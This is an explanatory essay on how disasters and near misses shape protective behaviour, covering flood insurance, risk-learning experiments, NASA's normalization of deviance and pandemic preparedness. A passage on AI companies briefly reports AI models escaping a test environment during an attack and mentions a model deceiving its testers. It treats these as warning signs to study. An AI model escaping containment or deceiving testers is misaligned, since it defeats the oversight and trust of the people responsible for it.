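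Petkov and Ortega conclude that people outside the zone learned something new. Many of them had probably never flooded before and had assumed they were safe because they were outside the official zone, whereas people inside it already knew they were at risk. This is plausible, but insurance was also much cheaper outside the zone, and evidence from one storm in one city cannot separate the effect of learning from the effect of price. The flooding itself seems to have mattered, because take-up rose most in tracts where more houses had flooded. Take-up barely changed after the scare over Hurricane Irene in August 2011, when the city stopped public transport and evacuated several hospitals but had little flooding.

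### Why one more flood changes people's minds

Anyone who knows a town's flood history should learn little from its latest flood. If a town has had 5 floods in 50 years, the estimated yearly probability is 10%. Another flood the next year raises the estimate to 11.8% (6 in 51), which is hardly a reason to rethink one's insurance.

Now suppose a resident uses recency weighting, giving recent years more weight than older ones:

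new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × outcome

The outcome is 100% in a year with a flood and 0% in a year without one. The same flood raises this resident's estimate from 10% to 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 100% = 28%. Each year without a flood then cuts the estimate by a fifth.

| Time | Estimate from the whole record | Estimate with recency weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flood | 10.0% | 10.0% |
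| Year of the flood | 11.8% | 28.0% |
| After 1 quiet year | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| After 3 quiet years | 11.1% | 14.3% |
| After 5 quiet years | 10.7% | 9.2% |
| After 10 quiet years | 9.8% | 3.0% |

These beliefs can lead to different purchases. To cover its running costs, the program traditionally charged 30% to 40% more than the damage it expected to pay for. If a policy costs 35% more than the expected damage at the true probability of 10%, a homeowner who compares the price with the damage they expect will buy when their own estimate of the probability is above 13.5%. The resident who uses the whole record never buys. The one who gives recent years more weight buys after the flood, renews through three quiet years and drops the policy in the fourth, when their estimate reaches 11.5%.

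Most people want insurance against ruin, and *Flood Underinsurance* (2024) estimates that 70% of uninsured households would benefit from buying flood cover. For someone who cares only about average losses, dropping the insurance is not obviously a mistake, since it costs more than those losses. The more serious problem with recency weighting is that, after ten quiet years, the resident thinks the danger is less than a third of what it is (the 3% in the last row).

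Gallagher tested a more general version of this model. A person with a full memory estimates the probability as

(S + α) / (t + α + β)

where S is the number of floods on record, t is the number of years, and α and β express what the person believed before seeing any evidence. In the version with forgetting, each past year counts for less by a factor δ for every year that has gone by since. If δ is 1, nothing fades. The 0.8 rule is the case where δ is 0.8, the record is long and the person had no prior belief, and it amounts to remembering about five years.

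Gallagher simulated both versions using county flood records from 1958 onward and compared the results with actual insurance purchases. The full-memory model predicted a smaller jump and a slower decline than actually occurred. Every version that fitted acceptably did best with δ below 1. According to the American Economic Association, full memory would have kept take-up above its old level for about 15 years longer than it actually stayed there.

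The formula could also explain the New York case without assuming that people forget. A homeowner just outside the flood zone might think the yearly chance of a flood is 1% but hold that belief weakly, as if it rested on only ten years of evidence (α = 0.1, β = 9.9). One flood raises the estimate to 1.1/11, or 10%. After ten years without another flood, it is still 1.1/21, or about 5%, five times the original estimate. A flood can thus have a large and lasting effect on someone who knew little beforehand, but hardly any on someone with a long record in mind.

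Giving recent events more weight makes sense when the risk is changing. Gallagher assumed that each community's flood risk stayed constant over the half-century, and found no sign that a flood one year made another more likely the following year. Scientists expect disaster-scale floods to become more frequent as the climate warms, so old records will become a worse guide to the risk. Even then, a few quiet years would not be good evidence that the risk had fallen.

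### Why the effect fades

The recency formula describes the decline but doesn't explain it. Residents may forget the flood, newcomers may never have known about it, or people may judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, which psychologists call availability bias.

Gallagher found mixed evidence on whether newcomers explain the decline. In shrinking communities, take-up stayed close to its higher level after a flood, while in growing ones, which have more new residents, it fell quickly. But the rise did not differ significantly between counties with many people moving in and counties with few. On average, about 5.5% of a county's population turned over each year. At that rate, about 84% of the people who lived through a flood would still be there three years later, and about 60% after nine. Newcomers alone could therefore explain some of a nine-year decline but very little of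 a three-year one, so the people who stayed may also have lowered their estimates of flood risk. However, county figures miss people who move across town and leave the policy with the house.

The television results fit availability bias best. A flood hundreds of miles away, in a place with a different flood history, makes flooding easy to imagine but gives people little information about the risk on their own street. House prices show a similar pattern. Bakkensen, Ding and Ma review one study in which homes near rivers in St. Louis County lost 6% to 10% of their value after a major flood, and another in which prices fell significantly but only temporarily.

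Availability bias and ordinary forgetting predict nearly the same curve, though, and Gallagher cannot distinguish them because the data count policies by community rather than by household. Records that track individual homeowners from one renewal to the next would help. Gallagher did find reasons to reject another explanation, that towns build defenses after a flood and residents then need less insurance. Insurance rose and declined in the same way after later floods in the same place, and engineers had finished most large flood-control projects before 1980.

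### What makes protection last

Protection against a rare event does little good if people keep it for only a few years. *Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther, 2012) found that new flood policies between 2001 and 2009 lasted a median of two to four years. If owners drop policies at a steady rate, a median of three years means that about 21% lapse each year. For a house with a 1% yearly chance of flooding, the chance that the next flood arrives while the policy is still in force is about 5%. Halving the lapse rate raises that chance to about 9%, and it reaches 50% only if the lapse rate falls to about 1% a year. The same arithmetic applies to any safeguard against a rare disaster that people must keep choosing to renew.

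Requirements can keep people insured, but only while someone enforces them. Homeowners in high-risk zones with federally backed loans must renew every year, according to FEMA's *Renewing Flood Insurance*. Resources' *Who Holds On to Their Flood Insurance* finds that people in those zones keep their policies longer, probably because of both the rule and the higher risk. But Gallagher notes that lenders and regulators did not widely enforce the rule, and estimates that 97% of policyholders bought by choice. In New York, people did not form a habit of buying insurance after three years of being required to have it. Kousky argues in *Buying Flood Insurance after the Hurricane* that the period after a disaster may be a good time to introduce requirements because people object less then, but she concedes that making households keep their policies could be harder.

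Other proposals would make it easier to stay insured. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues recommend multi-year contracts attached to the property, which would stay in force when the house is sold and so cover newcomers who know nothing of past floods. Gallagher suggests multi-year or automatically renewing contracts to lock in the high take-up just after a flood. There is good reason to expect automatic renewal to help. Wharton's *Encouraging Resiliency With Auto-Enrollment in Supplemental Flood Insurance Coverage* notes that enrolling people by default raises participation in retirement saving and debt repayment plans, though it adds that researchers had little field evidence on defaults in insurance.

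Higher prices can lead people to drop the insurance they bought after a flood. In 2021 FEMA began to set premiums according to each property's risk, which ended the stable prices that had made the earlier studies easier to interpret. Claims Journal (2025) reports an estimate that up to 13% of the households facing the largest increases dropped their policies. According to calculations published by EconoFact, the change raised the number of policies that owners did not renew from 31,000 to 84,000 a year. The cheap policies that New Yorkers outside the flood zone bought and kept are no longer widely available, so their coverage may not last either.

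Information that is new to people is the most promising way to keep them insured without compulsion, and in principle it need not come from a disaster. Petkov and Ortega (2025) argue in *Learning from experience* that more detailed information about local flood risk could persuade people to buy insurance before a flood. New York's experience gives some reason for doubt. In early 2013, FEMA released draft maps that put more than 20,000 additional buildings in the high-risk zone. Petkov and Ortega found no effect on insurance purchases, although the maps appeared so soon after Sandy that any effect would have been hard to separate from the storm's.

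## When does experience make people less careful?

Experience makes people less careful when most of it is uneventful. Homeowners who drop their flood insurance after a few quiet years are a mild example, because they have seen a flood. People who have never seen one have an even more reassuring past. A narrow escape can also reassure people if they credit a sturdy house rather than luck. In an organization, people can come to expect a known defect and stop worrying about it after a long run of narrow escapes.

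### Rare events in small samples

In 2004 Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options that paid or cost small sums. Half of the students read the possible outcomes and their odds on a screen. The others saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see what came up, before choosing one to play for real. One of the problems is a small model of the decision to buy insurance. It offered either

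- a certain loss of 3 points, or
- a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing.

The gamble loses 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better. Of the students who read the odds, 64% chose the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Each group had only 25 students, and a point was worth two cents, but students who learned by experience also tended to neglect rare outcomes in the other problems.

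Small samples explain most of this result. Students typically pressed each button about seven times, and a loss with a 10% chance fails to appear in seven tries 48% of the time (0.9^7). In this problem, 12 of the 25 button-pressers saw the big loss less often than its odds implied, and all 12 gambled. Only six of the other 13 did. Students also gave more weight to what they had seen most recently. The second half of their presses predicted 75% of their final choices, and the first half only 59%. The same recency weighting seems to drive flood insurance purchases.

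Real disasters are much rarer than one in ten, so a homeowner's own experience is even less likely to include one.

*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled 80 data sets from experiments of this kind, with more than 6,000 participants. On average, people who learned from experience made choices consistent with neglecting rare events 9.7 percentage points more often than people who read the odds. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and the other risky, as with insurance, and nearly vanished on this measure when both were risky. In 36% of trials, people stopped exploring before they had seen every possible outcome.

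Researchers have disagreed about whether small samples fully explain the gap between choices based on experience and choices based on stated odds. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes Fox and Hadar's 2006 objection that people may weigh what they saw sensibly but have seen too little. If so, telling people the odds should fix the problem. Wulff and colleagues found that small samples were the largest cause of the gap, but that some of it remained when the samples matched the true odds almost exactly.

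Telling people the odds does not always make them careful, either. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combines seven experiments in which 841 students in Australia and Britain played a game of 400 rounds. In each round they chose a house in one of three villages, one of which was safe. In the other two, every house had a 0.9% chance per round of a disaster that took hundreds of points from the occupant, and the screen showed these odds throughout. For half of the game, the risky villages earned players 25% fewer points on average than the safe one, counting disasters, yet players still chose them 48% of the time.

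Players did react to being hit. After their first disaster, 70% moved house immediately, although they lost points by moving and many moved only within the same risky village. In the next round only 25% moved. About 31% of all players were hit at least three times, so any of them who had moved to safety must have gone back. Some of this was reasonable, since in the other half of the game players earned almost the same on average in all three villages, and they were competing for a bonus of only about $2.50.

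*Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) reports six experiments with real money in which people were more likely to pay for protection when they saw the chance of a loss over many years instead of one (for example, 26% over a 30-year mortgage instead of 1% a year). The effect did not shrink as people repeated the decision and saw no loss. Stating the odds this way works only where someone knows the yearly odds.

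### Narrow escapes

Experiments by the management researchers Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin suggest that near misses often make people less careful. In principle they should have the opposite effect, because a near miss gives people more information than a year in which nothing goes wrong.

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011), in *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, asked members of the public and specialists in risk and natural disasters to make decisions about flood insurance and evacuation. According to a summary of the study on Newswise, people who had experienced a near miss chose less flood insurance than people who had not, and some chose none. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane. Both the specialists and the public made this mistake, even though the information they had indicated a high risk.

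People judge other people's near misses in much the same way. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who succeeded. An organization that promotes people on this basis will reward some of them for being lucky. In a further experiment, everyone received the same data on failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and tended to choose the riskier option.

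The effect depends on how people interpret the event. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, quotes a 2012 paper by the same team, which found that people underestimate later dangers when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, but become more careful when they see it as a disaster that almost happened. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman explains that the team calls a near miss "resilient" when good work prevented the accident and "vulnerable" when luck did. After a hurricane, for example, a homeowner might see a resilient near miss if they think about the roof that held, or a vulnerable one if they think about the oak that fell a yard away from it.

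Visible damage seems to push people toward the second reading. In later experiments, people who heard about a near miss that left no damage took fewer precautions than people who heard about one with obvious harm, or about no near miss. The village game fits this pattern. When a disaster hit a player's neighbors but spared the player, blackened houses appeared next door on the map, and the share of players who moved rose by 8 to 14 percentage points, compared with 45 to 53 points after a direct hit. A disaster in a different village had no detectable effect, whereas televised floods led distant viewers to buy insurance. The difference may be that players saw separate odds for each village.

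Sandman overstates the research on near misses by calling it "unequivocal" in showing that they reassure people more often than they alarm them. Most of the experiments asked people what they would do in imaginary situations, and at least one real case did not fit this pattern. Dillon recounts a 1998 study of Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after many residents had evacuated. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the earlier evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions about whether to leave. People also differ in how they tend to interpret near misses. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 respondents, whose scores predicted how people responded to an imaginary near miss.

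Organizations with good records can learn from near misses, within limits. Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015) reports on a study of airlines from 1990 to 2007. Airlines learned from near misses in recognized categories that were already known to have caused accidents, but they may have learned little from the rest. This is bad news for any new technology, because airlines tended to overlook kinds of failure that had never caused an accident, and most of the failures people fear from AI are of that sort.

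Managers can also affect how many near misses an organization notices. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, NASA recorded its near misses more fully and made better use of them when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of the project. The space shuttle Columbia, which broke up in 2003, launched when staff were reporting few near misses.

### What a safe outcome is evidence of

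It is reasonable to feel safer after things have gone well. Suppose an engineer thinks a system is equally likely to be sound, with a 1% chance of failing on each use, or weak, with a 20% chance. The chance of five uses without a failure is about 95% if the system is sound (0.99^5) and 33% if it is weak (0.8^5). After five such uses, the engineer should therefore raise the probability that the system is sound from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.33), or about 74%.

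Now suppose the engineer again starts with a 50% probability that the system is sound, then sees one use that ends safely but leaves damage. Among safe uses, damage appears in 5% of cases if the system is sound and 60% if it is weak. The probability of a safe use with damage is then 0.99 × 0.05, or about 5%, for a sound system, and 0.8 × 0.6, or 48%, for a weak one. The engineer's probability that the system is sound falls to about 9%.

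| What the engineer sees | Chance of this if sound | Chance of this if weak | Probability that the system is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| Five uses without trouble | 95% | 33% | 74% |
| One safe use with damage | 5% | 48% | 9% |

It is a mistake to count a use that caused damage but no failure as one more success. Suppose a system is damaged on its sixth use, after five good ones. An engineer who notes only that nothing failed will raise the probability that the system is sound from 74% to 78%, and put the chance of failure on the next use at about 5%. An engineer who takes the damage into account will lower the probability that the system is sound to 23%, and put the chance of failure at about 16%.

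If the damage in a near miss were equally common in sound and weak systems, it would not help the engineer tell them apart, and the reassuring interpretation would be correct. To learn from a near miss, someone therefore has to know, or at least estimate, how often a sound system produces the same damage.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

For years before it lost the space shuttle Challenger, NASA gradually accepted breaches of its own safety norms because nothing bad had yet followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch, called this process the *normalization of deviance*. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) summarizes Vaughan's account and applies it to AI companies.

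The shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had openly documented erosion of these seals on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle came home, NASA took its return as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued in a teleconference against launching the next morning, because the forecast was below freezing and the seals might fail in the cold. Their superiors overruled them, and NASA went ahead with the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board.

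Barkett and colleagues draw four mechanisms from the work of Vaughan and the safety researcher Sidney Dekker. The first is production pressure. The launch schedule had already slipped several times, and the burden of proof had shifted from the people who wanted to fly to the people who wanted to wait. The second is false assurance from past success. The third is structural secrecy, in which the division of labor and long reporting chains keep warnings from the people who could act on them, even when nobody is hiding anything. The fourth is the erosion of independent oversight as regulators grow close to the companies they regulate. Before two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, for example, Boeing's own employees did much of the safety analysis that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

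Like the engineer's five good uses, uneventful flights are evidence of safety, but they are weak evidence against a rare failure. Barkett and colleagues therefore go too far when they call it logically invalid to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. Flights that return with eroded seals, however, don't count as uneventful.

Under a rival explanation, known as the "amoral calculator" model, managers knowingly break safety norms because they expect to gain more than they lose. Such managers have a fair idea of the probability of an accident but bear too little of the loss, so fines and liability should help. Managers who have come to see the defect as normal underestimate that probability, so a larger fine for an accident they do not expect will change little. Outside inspection, or a rule that those who want to launch must prove the launch is safe, should work better on these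 managers.

According to Vaughan, the people who approved the Challenger launch sincerely thought it was safe. The engineers who objected did not, and the accident might not have happened if their objections had carried more weight. The Boeing case looks more like calculation. Barkett and colleagues write that Boeing's engineers knew the risks and that the company overrode their concerns under commercial pressure, which is close to the model they reject. Sincere belief and calculation could both occur in one company, with engineers who know the risk reporting to managers who have stopped believing in it.

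### Is the same thing happening at AI companies?

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms are present at the leading AI companies. Competition among them, and between the United States and China, makes safety tests look like delays. Developers treat good test scores and trouble-free releases as proof that the next, more capable model will be safe. Several safety researchers have resigned and said publicly that their companies put products ahead of safety. The companies also write, run and enforce most of their own safety policies, much as Boeing certified its own aircraft.

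The description is plausible, but the historical cases can't show that it predicts disaster, because all three ended in one. Barkett and colleagues chose Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX because investigators had documented them thoroughly. If 80% of organizations running dangerous technology had all four mechanisms, and the mechanisms made no difference to safety, there would still be about a 51% chance (0.8^3) that three disasters picked at random would all show them. Learning whether the mechanisms matter would require comparing organizations that failed with similar ones that did not. Barkett and colleagues accept that their cases show how the process works, not how often it ends in failure.

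Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, including nuclear power, aviation and health care, and they take this as a sign that the process is general. But if it is that common, finding it at an AI company is little help in predicting an accident there, since most airlines and power stations go most years without one. Three Mile Island is also a contested example. The usual explanation of the accident is that the reactor's parts interacted in ways its operators could not follow, and Barkett and colleagues offer their explanation as an addition to it.

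The evidence about AI companies comes from published policies, earlier research and statements by former employees. Those who resign in protest are a skewed sample, because colleagues who thought the company was behaving well had less reason to leave or speak. Barkett and colleagues also point to OpenAI's August 2026 report on the attack on Hugging Face. The attack shows that the models could escape a test environment. OpenAI missed early signs of it, which differs from NASA's case, where people saw the warning, discussed it and decided it was normal.

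Barkett and colleagues admit that they have no "smoking gun", since resignations and rewritten safety policies would also occur at companies that were learning and adapting. To distinguish learning from drift, they propose collecting successive versions of each company's safety policy and checking what the changes follow. A company that is learning should change its rules when new safety information appears, while one that is drifting should loosen them when a competitor makes a move. Nobody has yet run this test on a large scale. It would be difficult, because new models and new safety findings often arrive in the same month, and a looser rule may be right if the old one was stricter than necessary.

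Unlike NASA, AI companies also talk about these dangers constantly and employ many people to study them. Barkett and colleagues reply that awareness does not help if the organization's structure stays the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to show. Their paper is best read as a list of things to check, such as whether a company whose model deceives its testers without hurting anyone counts that as a test it survived or asks how often a sound system would behave that way.

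### When prevention works too well

Successful prevention can also make people less careful, because it removes the evidence that it was needed. This is sometimes called the *preparedness paradox*. An article for workplace safety specialists published by the American Industrial Hygiene Association (AIHA) compares the way most people see such precautions to snapping one's fingers to keep elephants away when there are no elephants.

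Suppose a safety valve cuts a factory's yearly chance of an explosion from 10% to 1%. With the valve in place, the chance of ten years without an explosion is about 90%. It would also be about 90% if the factory had a 1% yearly risk with or without the valve, so ten quiet years give the owner no evidence about which case is true. An owner who decides that the valve was a waste of money and removes it may be returning to a 10% yearly risk, which means a 41% chance of an explosion within five years.

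This problem differs from forgetting because better memory would not help. A homeowner who lets flood insurance lapse could still find the danger in the town's flood record, because insurance does not stop floods. But the factory owner could study ten years of perfect records and find no sign of danger, because the valve has prevented the explosions.

The owner can look for other evidence, though. Similar factories without a valve may have exploded, and a log of how often the valve opened would show how many times it was needed. AI developers can collect the same kind of evidence by counting the dangerous requests a safeguard blocks or testing a copy of the model with the safeguard switched off. Unless somebody gathers these figures, the finance department sees only the cost of a safety team that prevents every accident.

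## Did earlier epidemics prepare countries for the next one?

Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore changed their laws, hospitals and chains of command after SARS, as South Korea did after MERS, and all four relied on those changes in the first weeks of COVID-19. This is the strongest evidence for the claim that harm leads to lasting protection. But Canada also had a SARS outbreak and let much of what it built afterward decay. Studies comparing many countries suggest that a serious past outbreak made governments respond faster, though this finding depends on about ten places, most of them near China.

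### What four Asian governments changed

SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome) is caused by a coronavirus closely related to the one behind COVID-19. It appeared in southern China in November 2002, reached 28 other countries and territories, and killed 774 people.

SARS killed 73 people in Taiwan, where local and central officials had overlapping powers at the time. *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis* (Lin, Wu and Wu, 2020) describes the reforms that followed. Under the amended Communicable Disease Control Act, the health ministry alone can declare an epidemic emergency, and a single command center coordinates all the agencies. Taiwan also organized a network of hospitals with 1,100 beds in negative-pressure rooms, which stop contaminated air from flowing out, and 21,000 in other isolation rooms.

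On December 31, 2019, Taiwanese officials began boarding direct flights from Wuhan, the Chinese city where COVID-19 first spread, to check passengers for symptoms. The command center opened on January 20, one day before Taiwan recorded its first case. By January 24 the government had barred Wuhan residents from entering and stopped exports of medical masks.

Of these preparations, the government's power to requisition factories mattered most to Taiwan's mask supply. Before its first case, Taiwan held 44 million surgical masks and 1.93 million N95 respirators, which filter out fine particles (Chiang, Chiang and Chiang, 2020, *Maintaining mask stockpiles in the COVID-19 pandemic*). At the first ration of two surgical masks per person per week, the stock would have lasted Taiwan's roughly 24 million people less than a week. Daily output, however, rose from 2.4 million masks in late January to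 13 million in early March.

Hong Kong had the most SARS deaths per person. The disease infected 1,755 people there, including 386 health workers, and killed 299. *Evolution and Control of COVID-19 Epidemic in Hong Kong* describes how an expert committee's 44 main recommendations led to a new Centre for Health Protection in 2004. In 2020 the city isolated every known case in a hospital or similar facility, and for the first 300 days no health worker in the public hospitals caught COVID-19 at work. But in late February 2022, the more contagious Omicron variant was infecting over 10,000 people a day.

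SARS infected 238 people in Singapore and killed 33, and 41% of those infected were health workers. The government responded with a pandemic plan, a national alert scale and a permanent crisis command, as *Singapore's Pandemic Preparedness* explains. It also built a 330-bed center for infectious diseases and a network of more than 800 clinics that it could call on in an outbreak, according to *Policy disparities in fighting COVID-19 among Japan, Italy, Singapore and China*. These measures suited a disease that had spread mainly in hospitals. Singapore's first major COVID-19 outbreak began in dormitories for foreign workers, and in April 2020 the government ordered a lockdown that lasted until June. *Moving toward a common goal via cross-sector collaboration* (Kim, Goh and Kang, 2022) describes a much wider effort than in 2003, with private firms housing patients and making masks, but the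 firms and ministries worked out many of these arrangements during the crisis.

South Korea learned from a different coronavirus disease, MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome). In 2015 a single infected traveler started an outbreak that infected 186 people, many of them in hospitals, and killed 38. The country already had a crisis division and a national plan, drawn up after the World Health Organization (WHO) urged governments to prepare following SARS. But South Korea had escaped SARS almost entirely, and a plan based on other countries' experience did not stop MERS. After the outbreak, the government drew up a list of 48 reforms (Witek and Schwartz, 2022, *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*).

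Three of the reforms proved especially useful in 2020:

- A new operations center monitored infectious diseases around the clock.
- Regulators could approve a new test in an emergency in one to two weeks instead of several months, according to *Experiences and Lessons Learned from COVID-19 Pandemic Management in South Korea*.
- Officials could trace patients through card payments, phone locations and security cameras, and had to publish where they had been. *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* adds that people in isolation gained a right to paid leave, which made it easier for them to comply.

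The health agency had also been developing a general coronavirus test since 2017. By January 31, 2020, 18 sites offered a COVID-19 test that gave results in six hours, and within a month the country was testing about 10,000 people a day. In the United States, a fault in the government's first test slowed mass screening.

These powers had drawbacks. In March 2020, after a public debate about privacy, South Korea cut back the personal details it published. Lin and colleagues argue that Taiwan had no legal basis for publishing the names of some quarantined travelers, and warn that emergency measures tend to become normal. Some of the powers a government keeps after an epidemic may be worth giving up.

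### Did SARS predict a faster response?

The four cases are persuasive, but people remember them because they went well, so comparing many countries is a fairer test. Ru, Yang and Zou (2020), in *Combating the COVID-19 pandemic*, compared 178 countries and territories, excluding mainland China. SARS had infected people in 28 of them and killed people in 10.

The first test measured public attention. Google scores how common a search is in each place from 0 to 100. Between January 20 and 31, 2020, when most countries had no COVID-19 cases, the average score for "SARS" was 2.6. Places with past SARS deaths scored about 14 points higher than others, and places with any past SARS cases scored about 6 points higher. Searches for "coronavirus" showed a similar pattern.

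The second test covered government action in 142 countries up to May 10, 2020. Ru and colleagues followed each government from the country's first confirmed case until it adopted the strictest version of a measure, such as closing all schools. They estimated the chance that it would act on a given day if it had not yet done so:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁C + β₂C·D + β₃D + controls)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline chance on day t, C is the natural logarithm of one plus the number of confirmed cases, and D is 1 if SARS had killed anyone in the country and 0 otherwise. The controls include national income, population, trade with China and continent. A one-unit rise in C, or about a 2.7-fold rise in cases, multiplies the chance of acting by exp(β₁) in countries without SARS deaths and by exp(β₁ + β₂) in countries with them. For schools, β₁ was 0.602 and β₂ was 0.738, so the multipliers were 1.8 and 3.8.

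| Measure | Multiplier without SARS deaths | Multiplier with SARS deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Closing schools | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Closing workplaces | 1.4 | 3.8 |
| Canceling public events | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Limiting gatherings | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Limiting travel within the country | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| Limiting international travel | 1.2 | 2.1 |

Governments of countries where SARS had killed people reacted more sharply to rising cases on all six measures. When Ru and colleagues counted every country with SARS cases as experienced, whether or not anyone had died, the differences were generally smaller, and two of the six were no longer statistically significant. The paper's headline percentages, such as 114.51% for schools, come from dividing one multiplier by another and have no clear meaning.

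The model measures how steeply a government's response increased as cases grew, which is not quite the same as how early it acted. It also begins at the first confirmed case, so it misses Taiwan's inspections of flights from Wuhan three weeks earlier. Since it counts only the strictest version of each measure, a government that contained the virus with tracing and masks would appear slow.

### Other explanations

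Geography is the most obvious alternative explanation, because places close to China were more likely to have had SARS and had more reason to worry in January 2020. Ru and colleagues found the same pattern after removing Asia from the sample, but by the WHO's count only three countries outside Asia had any SARS deaths. Canada had dozens, and France and South Africa had one each. One death in 2003 is unlikely to have changed how France reacted 17 years later, so the test without Asia is largely a test of whether Canada was unusual.

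Richer or better-run states may also respond faster to any crisis. *The determinants of COVID-19 morbidity and mortality across countries* (Chang, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared 91 countries during 2020, controlling for income, hospital beds, the strength of the legal system and trust in government. Countries with more SARS cases in 2003 still had fewer COVID-19 cases and deaths. The coefficients imply that a country one standard deviation higher on the SARS measure had about 27% fewer weekly cases and 39% fewer deaths, while a country one standard deviation higher on trust had about 12% fewer deaths. These estimates are less certain than they look, because Chang and colleagues ran a separate comparison each week and treated the agreement between weeks as evidence, even though every comparison used the same 91 countries.

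*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, a comparison of 177 countries and territories up to September 2021, suggests that trust mattered more than official preparedness. Preparedness scores had no meaningful connection with infection rates, but countries where people trusted their government and each other had fewer infections. This counts against the idea that plans and capacity were enough, although the scores may miss what made South Korea's or Taiwan's plans work, such as the ability to approve a test in two weeks.

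*Why were some countries more successful than others* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared 80 countries in a regression and found that those with past epidemic experience lost more years of life to COVID-19. Countries that acted quickly tended to lose fewer, whether or not they had that experience. But the study counts any country that had recorded SARS, MERS, Zika or Ebola as experienced. That covers 58% of the sample and puts the United States, where nobody died of SARS, in the same group as Hong Kong. The disagreement between the studies makes sense if severe outbreaks change governments and a few imported cases do not. The Slovak flood survey found a similar pattern among households.

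Mainland China fits that reading less well, even though SARS killed more people there than anywhere else. *Effective COVID-19 Control* found that Hong Kong, Taiwan, Vietnam and Singapore acted much faster at the onset, while mainland China fell behind and then caught up. China's nationwide response began less than two months after the first COVID-19 case, compared with about five months for SARS, according to *Appraisal of China's Response to the Outbreak of COVID-19*. In Shenzhen, a southern city of 22 million people with close ties to the province around Wuhan, health officials used a rapid response system that dated from SARS. The city had confirmed only 451 cases by March 31, 2020, *How Shenzhen, China avoided widespread community transmission* reports. China had become better at containing an epidemic, but Lin and colleagues write that the authorities still silenced doctors at the end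 of December 2019.

The best way to address the rival explanations is to compare one country's responses to two epidemics. South Korea had much the same culture, location and wealth in 2020 as in 2015, when it mishandled MERS, but its laws and laboratories had changed and its people remembered the outbreak. The comparison is imperfect because the two viruses spread differently and a new government had taken office in between. Still, it is better evidence than a regression whose result depends on ten places.

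### A survey of protective behavior in China

Individuals may also learn from epidemics. For *Does Public Health Emergency Experience Have an Impact on Individual Reactions*, Zhang, Ou and Guo (2023) surveyed 1,000 people in six Chinese provinces between April 29 and May 8, 2020. People who had experienced an earlier health emergency saw the risk of COVID-19 much as others did, but took more precautions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge from an earlier emergency guides behavior without first making people more afraid.

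The idea is plausible, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Only 12 respondents had faced an earlier emergency as a patient or a frontline worker. They scored 0.9 standard deviations above average on precautions. The average respondent took about nine of the ten precautions on the list, such as wearing a mask outdoors, so this was a difference of less than one precaution. The difference was no longer statistically significant in a regression that also accounted for risk perception and other experience.

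A second group of 380 people counted as having "witnessed" an emergency only because they were 47 or older. Zhang and colleagues chose that age by looking for the point at which risk perception and precautions changed, so the two age groups were bound to differ. COVID-19 was also more dangerous to older people, which gave them more reason to be careful. The reported effect for this group is identical to its average score under all four statistical methods, which suggests that the effect does not compare the group with similar younger people.

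### Panic and neglect

Public health experts use the phrase "panic and neglect" for the cycle in which money for epidemic preparedness rises during a crisis and falls after it. The United States went through this cycle twice in the decade before COVID-19. During the H1N1 flu pandemic of 2009, the federal government handed out more than 85 million N95 respirators and then did not replenish the stockpile. Five months into the COVID-19 pandemic, shortages of protective equipment were still hampering health workers.

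The second cycle followed the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which killed more than 11,000 people. The White House created an office for global health threats, and Congress allocated $1 billion to a program that helped other countries detect outbreaks. A new administration dissolved the office within two years, and in 2019 funding for global health security fell by half. The US disease control agency's staff in China shrank from about 47 to 14.

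US officials remembered the danger. Outgoing staff briefed the new administration on pandemics in January 2017. From January to August 2019 the government ran a simulated pandemic called Crimson Contagion, and the draft report described an underfunded, underprepared and uncoordinated federal response. The warnings were accurate, and the government had months to act on them. In the terms of the household studies, officials still believed in the risk but had stopped acting on it.

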